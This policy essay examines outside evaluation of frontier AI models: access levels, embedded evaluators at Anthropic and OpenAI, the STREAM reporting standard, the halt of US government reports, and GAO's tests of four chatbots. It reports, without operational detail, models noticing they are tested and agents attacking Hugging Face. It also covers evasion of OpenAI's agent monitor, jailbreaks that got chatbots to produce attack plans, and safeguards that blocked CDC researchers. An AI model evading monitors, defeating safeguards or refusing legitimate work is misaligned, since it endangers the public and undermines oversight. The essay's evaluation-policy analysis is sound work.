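When a model fails to help an outside tester with a dangerous laboratory step, it may lack the knowledge, its developer may have trained it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters because an attacker may be able to undo a refusal or get past a filter. Charnock and colleagues point out that internal information can help identify the cause. The developer's test reports show whether its staff switched off the safeguards, how hard they worked on elicitation and what score they had decided to treat as dangerous. An outsider who knows this can concentrate on the weakest part of the developer's testing.

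Developers have often offered much less. OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance was useful, but METR could not verify it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model shortly before release is not enough. The developer's staff may already have used the model for months, the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors the model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo's main example is an incident in mid-2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a final check could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to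 become an embedded assessor, but its point that staff use models before release is hard to dispute.

### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL1 to AL3) so that companies and evaluators could state exactly what access an outsider had received.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, including the model's written reasoning; versions without safety training; filters on or off | Also the probability of each word, and training on the evaluator's own data | Also the model's full internal calculations |
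| Developer's own tests | Statements about what they found and how staff elicited it | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Training data | Topics included and left out | Same as AL1 | Detailed breakdown of the contents |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Assurance | Basic: finds obvious weaknesses | More targeted and reliable | Probably the most accurate available |
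| Suitable for | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |
| Standard in the EU Code of Practice | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative methods |

One benefit of AL2 is that it helps evaluators assess rare answers. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but if customers asked a million times, it would appear about 1,000 times. With AL2, the evaluator can read the probability of each word and estimate the chance of that answer without having to see it.

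The last row of the table is Charnock and colleagues' own reading of the EU Code of Practice. The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term precisely, and the researchers warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. The Code treats 20 working days as suitable for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week in 2025, so even AL1 requires more time than some evaluators had been getting.

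AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for an outside evaluation, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation is about. It also recommends that evaluators see the developer's relevant internal results and known vulnerabilities. AEF-1 can therefore help an evaluator decide whether to accept a job, while the access levels help readers judge how much confidence the finished work deserves.

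Deeper access also creates risks. An evaluator who can retrain a model could produce a more dangerous version, and one who works for several companies may accidentally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with temporary accounts, reading rooms on their own premises and connections that keep the model on their servers. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach".

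### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access close to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions, and compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic provides equipment and workspace for the team's six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

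Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and weaker rights to publish.

METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic in public. In May, after seeing non-public material, METR (2026) wrote that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed.

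On 5 November METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The ability to speed up AI research counts as a dangerous capability because it could produce much stronger models before anyone has adequate safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

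The disagreement shows why an outsider needs the internal version of a result. Anthropic's public report said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

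According to METR's main report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still give its overall conclusions, say that they depended on redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than undisclosed editing, but readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

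Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a believable safety reason, since faster rivals could make everyone less careful, but a company might also give it to protect an ordinary commercial secret. A second evaluator or a government tester could read the redacted passages and state whether they support METR's conclusions.

### Doubts about embedded evaluators

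Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, so the comparison with bank examiners is weak. METR's public criticism is good evidence that the ties have not silenced it, but it doesn't address the objection about authority.

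Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor normally checks a standardised claim by a settled method, and that neither exists yet for the risk that people lose control of AI. If experts have to rely on judgement, Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that others can argue with it and standards can develop. This argument applies more to an estimate of how fast a company's research is progressing than to a biological protocol, which nobody should publish for the sake of debate.

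Embedded evaluators also increase the number of people who could leak a secret. If each has the assumed 0.5% chance of leaking it, six evaluators add about 3% to the risk. Attackers can also target an evaluator's own systems. In August METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to paid-for AI models in March, and that in May they had tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Keeping the material on the developer's equipment, as Anthropic does, avoids some of this risk.

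### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, sets more limited terms. Each of the four assessors works on an agreed subject. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Scope | Limits on publication | Findings by early December 2026 |
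|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad access to internal tools and information | Redactions, but no veto | Two reports on research speed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers; six staff for four months | Redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | None apparent |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitoring is planned | OpenAI's general terms | None apparent |
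| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of internal tests for deception and similar behaviour; six weeks from early December | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models | None, as work was only starting |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published | None apparent |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.)

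Most of this work concerns how models behave, and very little concerns whether they help people carry out attacks. None of these four projects will provide an outside check on a biological uplift result. Goodfire's project is technically the most unusual because it may now be close to having full access to the internals of a closed model. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full access.

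Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot. OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It pays for computing but not for the assessors' time. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

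The ban on publishing results about internal-only models works as a veto over one class of findings. This matters a great deal because a company's most capable models are often unreleased. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so somebody outside the management will see them. But a rival with a similar model, or a government that needs to prepare, may learn nothing about them.

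Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researcher Sydney Von Arx, who complained that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but agreed that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

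Outside evaluators can find problems even on short visits. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

### The pledge to hire auditors

On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement sets deadlines for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Anthropic says the original pledge was to work with external auditors "or evaluators". According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says its four assessors fulfil its commitments under the Accord.

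A company could therefore meet the deadline with an arrangement as narrow as a six-week pilot. Before relying on an auditor's approval, a reader should find out whether the auditor saw internal results, looked at unreleased models, and could have published an unfavorable finding.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees also carry information to evaluators, and a 2026 dispute showed that this can be risky for them. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

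In an open letter on 8 October, the three fired OpenAI researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. They said messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been integral to the job until the week before. The letter's addressees included the board's safety committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

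OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns.

Both accounts could be sincere. A researcher who works with an outside evaluator may think that permission to talk to the evaluator covers the subject of the work, while a security team may think it covers only certain documents, sent in a certain way. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the instructions the three had received. Even if OpenAI was right about the breach, its remaining staff now have a strong reason to tell evaluators less.

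### What staff may tell an evaluator

NPR explains that under OpenAI's November terms, Apollo can speak to employees on a pre-approved list and can ask for more people to be added. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

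These rules protect employees on the list, who at least know that the conversation is allowed, but they offer little to a worried employee who is not on it, because contacting Apollo will alert the company. Under a better rule, the company would tell all staff in writing which subjects they can discuss freely, which need approval and who can give it within a day or two. It would also give them a confidential way to raise concerns about the evaluation itself, such as a suspicion that managers have withheld a bad result. A shared log of documents would make it much easier to settle later arguments about who sent what.

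The law protects some disclosures, mostly those to governments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Staff need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. A 2016 US law also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer only to report a suspected violation of law.

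METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company, so an employee who takes a concern to METR probably falls outside both protections. Company policy doesn't clearly protect that employee either. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises not to retaliate against people who raise concerns in good faith through its listed channels, and OpenAI says staff may report to government agencies. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, once called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment from any leading AI company, and noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none. A developer could protect employees who talk to an evaluator by promising, in its contract with the evaluator, not to punish them for what they disclose to it in good faith.

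### University researchers with no contract

Most academics have no agreement with a developer and must use what is openly available.

| Route | What the researcher gets | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid account | The released model with its safeguards on | The developer, through its terms of service | Safeguards hide the model's full ability |
| Research credits | Usually the same model at lower cost | The developer's staff | The researcher depends on the company |
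| Open-weight model | The whole model, including its internal workings | Nobody, once it is public | Needs computing power, and closed models may be stronger |
| Restricted data, such as the Microsoft toxin study | Hazardous details, on agreed terms | Expert reviewers at IBBIS | Covers only that material |

Charnock and colleagues note that limits on the number of questions can prevent a researcher with an ordinary account from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result. Terms of service also commonly forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tests them without permission risks losing the account.

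A developer that vets applicants itself can exclude critics as well as thieves. The arrangement at IBBIS is better in this respect because reviewers at a separate organisation judge each request.

Access rules can exclude researchers because of their nationality or location, even when nobody suspects them of anything. Under US export rules, showing controlled technical information to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Basic research is usually exempt, but a promise of secrecy can end the exemption, as in the bird flu dispute. An American professor with access to an unpublished result might therefore have to keep a foreign doctoral student out of the project. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so a Chinese student can normally open an account in London but not in Beijing. When Anthropic limited Mythos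 5.1 to American organisations, it also shut out European universities.

Researchers can also be excluded, less obviously, because of their affiliations or a lack of money. Anthropic sensibly says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, but a university group that relies on a developer's free credits may struggle to meet that condition, and a group without such help has to find the money elsewhere. Transluce takes no fee, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but few academic departments could send six people to San Francisco for four months.

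Academics could also contribute tests without seeing anything hazardous. A researcher could write the questions and scoring rules, and an embedded assessor could run them on the model with its safeguards off and return only the scores. The researcher could not follow up on a strange answer, but would need no clearance, export licence or desk at the company. This arrangement would also fit the view of Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who said, according to EconoTimes, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

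## What to publish

A hospital choosing a model, a senator drafting a bill and a researcher with no contract with the developer all depend on published evaluation results, first to check the developer's claims. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the published tests for the research group Epoch AI and thought the precaution was largely justified. They could judge it because Anthropic had described ten biological evaluations, with thresholds for many of them.

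Comparing models is harder because each developer mostly runs its own tests. Ho and Berg could not tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial of how much a model helps someone acquire bioweapons, although o4-mini was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4. An outside team can give every model the same test. In August 2026 The Next Web reported that researchers at the network equipment company Cisco had tried to talk 15 models from five developers past their safeguards on biological weapons. Their success rates ranged from 8% to 88% across the models.

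Legislators can't do much with a score. They need to know what it implies, and whether anyone outside the company agrees.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues wrote their reporting standard, STREAM, with these readers in mind. The three lead authors each extended an earlier checklist, then they merged their drafts and took comments from 23 outside experts in government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to grade two real model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response.

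The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** what the test measures, which threat it bears on, what score would settle the question, and a sample item.
- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how far the graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they tried to get its best performance.
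- **Model performance:** average or best scores, the margin of error, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, what the developer expects of its next models, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

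A typical benchmark has to meet between 19 and 23 criteria, because some apply only in certain cases, such as when people grade the answers or when there is a human baseline. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Information counts only if it appears in the model report itself, even if the test's designers have published it elsewhere, because readers should not have to piece the evidence together from several papers.

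Under STREAM, a developer loses no points for withholding hazardous details if an independent body has seen and vouched for them. It can also redact most of a sample question without losing points, as long as readers can still see how hard the task is. A developer that scores badly therefore can't easily blame its score on the need to withhold hazardous information.

The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get full marks, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks, and warn that it is not sufficient for uplift trials or red-teaming. The standard also can't detect whether a developer is lying about its results.

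### One benchmark result, reported two ways

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their criteria with examples about an invented model called Apex 2.7. The examples do not all describe the same test, but the table treats them as if they did and compares them with a sparse report of the same result, which is also invented.

| Part of the report | Thin version | Version that follows STREAM |
|---|---|---|
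| Threat | "We tested for biological risk" | Whether the model gives novices PhD-level help with laboratory techniques |
| Test | Its name | 48 questions, each with about six laboratory steps to check |
| Answer key | Nothing | Written by two microbiologists, checked by two more, five disputed questions dropped |
| Model | "Apex 2.7" | One version without safeguards and the version on public release |
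| Elicitation | "Standard methods" | Six researchers for eight weeks, with named tools and techniques |
| Score | 47% | 47.3% on average over ten runs, probably between 42.1% and 52.5%; 68.8% in the best run |
| Score with more effort | Nothing | 63.7% with extra software, higher limits and the best of five attempts |
| Human comparison | "Below expert level" | 15 experts with doctorates averaged 62% |
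| Meaning | "Low risk" | A score below 60%, a line set in advance, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill |

The thin version is accurate, but a reader would conclude from it that the model falls well short of an expert. The full version shows that the model scored above both the safety line and the experts' average once the testers tried harder. The developer might still have good reasons to think the risk is low, but it would have to explain them.

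None of the added rows contains a protocol or names a pathogen. Most of the hazardous material in a benchmark like this is in the questions and answers, and the developer could redact nearly all of it.

### What developers have disclosed

Ho and Berg's review covers eight developers as of June 2025. Benchmarks with automatic scoring made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These results were the easiest for outsiders to interpret because sample questions were usually public. But models had already reached the top of most public benchmarks, apart from the Virology Capabilities Test. Ho and Berg found low scores reassuring but high scores ambiguous, because written questions leave out much of the real work.

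The other evaluations were much vaguer. In Anthropic's bioweapons trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the company set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that, or 125%. Readers couldn't tell whether scores could exceed 100% or the threshold was impossible to reach, because Anthropic had published neither the range of scores nor the marking scheme.

Anthropic was still the most open of the eight. OpenAI reported four biological evaluations for o3 and o4-mini, in a section that seemed much shorter than those for its earlier models. Google DeepMind and Meta reported even less. As far as Ho and Berg could find, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they ran such tests. Critics could find the puzzle about 125% only because the report gave the numbers, so developers have an unfortunate incentive to avoid such criticism by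 publishing nothing.

By 2026 the leading developers were at least saying publicly when they thought a model was dangerous. OpenAI has rated both GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 "High" for biological risk, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic published its doubts about Claude Opus 4.6. These warnings are useful but coarse. GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 came out about a year apart, and readers can't tell from the shared rating how much more the second model can do. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was also too coarse to show that its private estimate was just below two.

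### What companies promise to publish

Developers should state in advance what they will publish in their safety frameworks, the policies for managing catastrophic risks. McCaslin and colleagues quote promises that two developers made in 2025. OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for releasing the model. Anthropic promised "key information", "not including sensitive details". Readers can check OpenAI's promise item by item, but Anthropic decides what is key and what is sensitive. Anthropic nevertheless disclosed more than OpenAI in that year's model reports, so the wording of a promise is a poor guide to how much a company will disclose.

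*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies could do a good deal better by adopting practices their peers already use, even though a young industry will naturally compare poorly with nuclear power. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

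The recurring problem was how much discretion companies kept. They wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", and rarely made clear who would make the final decision. Some had weakened earlier commitments without publishing a justification. Stelling and colleagues graded only what the companies had written down, so a firm with a vague framework may behave better or worse than its score.

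The law may now be encouraging developers to write vague frameworks. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each breach of their own rules, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a breach. Precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, so the threat of fines could lead companies to promise less. Legislators could remove this incentive by listing what every model report must contain, perhaps starting from the STREAM criteria.

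### Hazardous or only inconvenient

Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy protects the public, but they doubt that this explains all of it, because reports also leave out details that seem harmless. It is best to judge each detail separately. The judgements below are rough, and an unusual test could change some of them.

| Detail that a report may omit | Use to an attacker | Why a developer might prefer to omit it |
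|---|---|---|
| Range of possible scores | None | Shows how near the model came to the threshold |
| Marking scheme | Considerable, if it lists the steps of a working plan | Critics could dispute the grading |
| Testers' qualifications, without names | None | The testers may not have been specialists |
| Whether safeguards were on | Very little | A score with safeguards on looks safer |
| Hours spent on elicitation | Very little | A short effort weakens a claim of safety |
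| Phrasing that defeats the safeguards | Considerable | Embarrassing until the developer fixes it |
| Time between the result and release | None | May show that staff were rushed |
| Disagreements among staff | Usually none | Lawyers and journalists could use them |

By this count most of the missing details are only inconvenient, but that doesn't mean anybody is hiding them. McCaslin and colleagues point out that several teams often write a model report together under a tight commercial deadline, and some details are probably left out because nobody was responsible for including them. A template would fix those omissions and make deliberate ones easier to see.

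Companies also weaken their own case for secrecy. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* says that in April 2026 biosecurity experts gave the New York Times transcripts in which chatbots described how to acquire genetic material and assemble dangerous pathogens. SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. If so, the companies have little reason to withhold similar transcripts from their own tests. They could argue that the danger lies in a model gathering scattered facts into something usable. This is a good argument for withholding the transcripts, but companies that make it can't also dismiss the answers as harmless because the facts were already public.

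### The US testing centre stops publishing

Readers who don't trust a developer's account would normally turn to a government tester. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) relayed claims by several people familiar with the matter that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The article appeared on 10 June, eight days after President Trump's order on classified testing.

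Officials have said little publicly about the reasons for the halt, but there is a reasonable security case for it. Thieves will give more weight to a government finding that a named model is exceptionally good at hacking than to a company's own claim. A public report could also let readers infer a classified result for the same model. Developers hand over their models voluntarily, sometimes without safeguards, and might hand over less if officials published every finding. A pause would be sensible while officials worked out which parts of a result they could still release.

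These reasons justify withholding details, and perhaps delaying a report until after a model's release, but they don't justify total silence. OpenAI already publicly rates its models as "High" risk, so a short government statement agreeing or disagreeing would tell an attacker little new. Without that statement, the public loses an independent check on the company's claim. Silence also undermines STREAM's treatment of hazardous details, which depends on a third party being free to confirm publicly what it has seen.

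In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In October Senators Cantwell and Rounds pressed the administration for federal safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

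The centre, by now called CAISSI, was in a weak position to resist pressure. It had about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

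Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more funding. Both could be right. No altered finding has been documented so far, but one would be very hard to detect if the centre published nothing. The Associated Press contrasts this with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. The comparison works for headline results, but less well for detailed ones, which could help someone cause harm in a way that crash data can't.

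### The Accountability Office's test of four chatbots

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, did publish its test results. It secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. Staff randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bomb attack or an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced a workable plan in less than 12 hours. GAO dated its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16 October and released it on 18 November.

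| What GAO published | What GAO withheld |
|---|---|
| The four products it tested | Which product gave which plan |
| The general type of attack | The instructions for carrying it out |
| That the plans included specific places, and in three cases a date or season | The places and dates |
| That safeguards reacted every time, and that common techniques got past them | The prompts |
| That experts judged the plans workable | The technical details they checked |
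| The companies' replies | |

GAO also printed a redacted timeline from one plan and altered versions of a map and an image that the chatbots had made. It shared its findings with the companies when they asked, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). This approach is close to the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers for biology, but GAO's main point was that safeguards had failed, and the tiers don't clearly allow saying that publicly.

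Hiding which product gave which plan probably did little for security, since all four failed. A better reason for hiding it is that GAO tested each chatbot only once and the scenarios differed, so a table naming the products would have looked like a ranking that the evidence didn't support. Even so, Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

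Anthropic said it designs its safeguards in layers because any one of them can fail. One company reported that its model had answered about a third of GAO's more than 300 prompts harmlessly, refused another third and steered the rest towards something less harmful. GAO's Kevin Walsh called this "almost showing off their safeguards". The figures show that the safeguards often worked, but that is little protection if an attacker can keep trying. However, a person who needs hundreds of attempts gives the company more chances to notice and close the account.

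GAO conceded that the information "wasn't new", but argued that the danger lay in getting a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. That is a claim about uplift, or how much the chatbots would add to an attacker's abilities, which this kind of test can't measure. The finding is strong evidence that the safeguards failed, but weaker evidence about uplift.

Hassan, whom FedScoop expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee in the next Congress, cited the report as proof that the threat is "no longer theoretical" and called on Congress to act. A result that only officials have read can't create this kind of pressure.

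### Whether publication has helped attackers or prompted fixes

There seems to be no public case of an attacker using a published evaluation. ABC News mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who used AI to plan shootings, and users in Yemen who tried and failed to build missiles with Anthropic's model, but it does not link any of them to a published evaluation. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that publishing is safe, because attackers rarely explain what they have read. Developers have also kept the most dangerous material out of their reports, so nobody has really tested what would happen if that material were published.

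The evidence that publication prompts fixes is also weak. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring, but the report was not yet public, and they could have made the improvements without it. After the New York Times story, companies said they were strengthening their safeguards but gave no details that outsiders could check. The clearest fix, in the Microsoft study of DNA screening, came from private disclosure, although the prospect of publication may have given everyone a useful deadline.

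Developers like to advertise safety improvements, so if published evaluations often led to fixes, there should be more examples by now. The shortage of examples suggests that publication does more to inform customers, researchers and legislators than to get particular weaknesses fixed. Public pressure may also lead to clumsy fixes. The Next Web reported that Claude's safeguards blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, although it is unclear whether publicity contributed to the safeguards' strictness.

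Testers could get better evidence with little extra work. GAO still has its prompts and could rerun them on the current versions of the four chatbots, then publish only how many of the old techniques still work. If it ran the prompts just before releasing a report and again six months later, comparing the results would give a rough idea of how much the companies had fixed after the findings became public.
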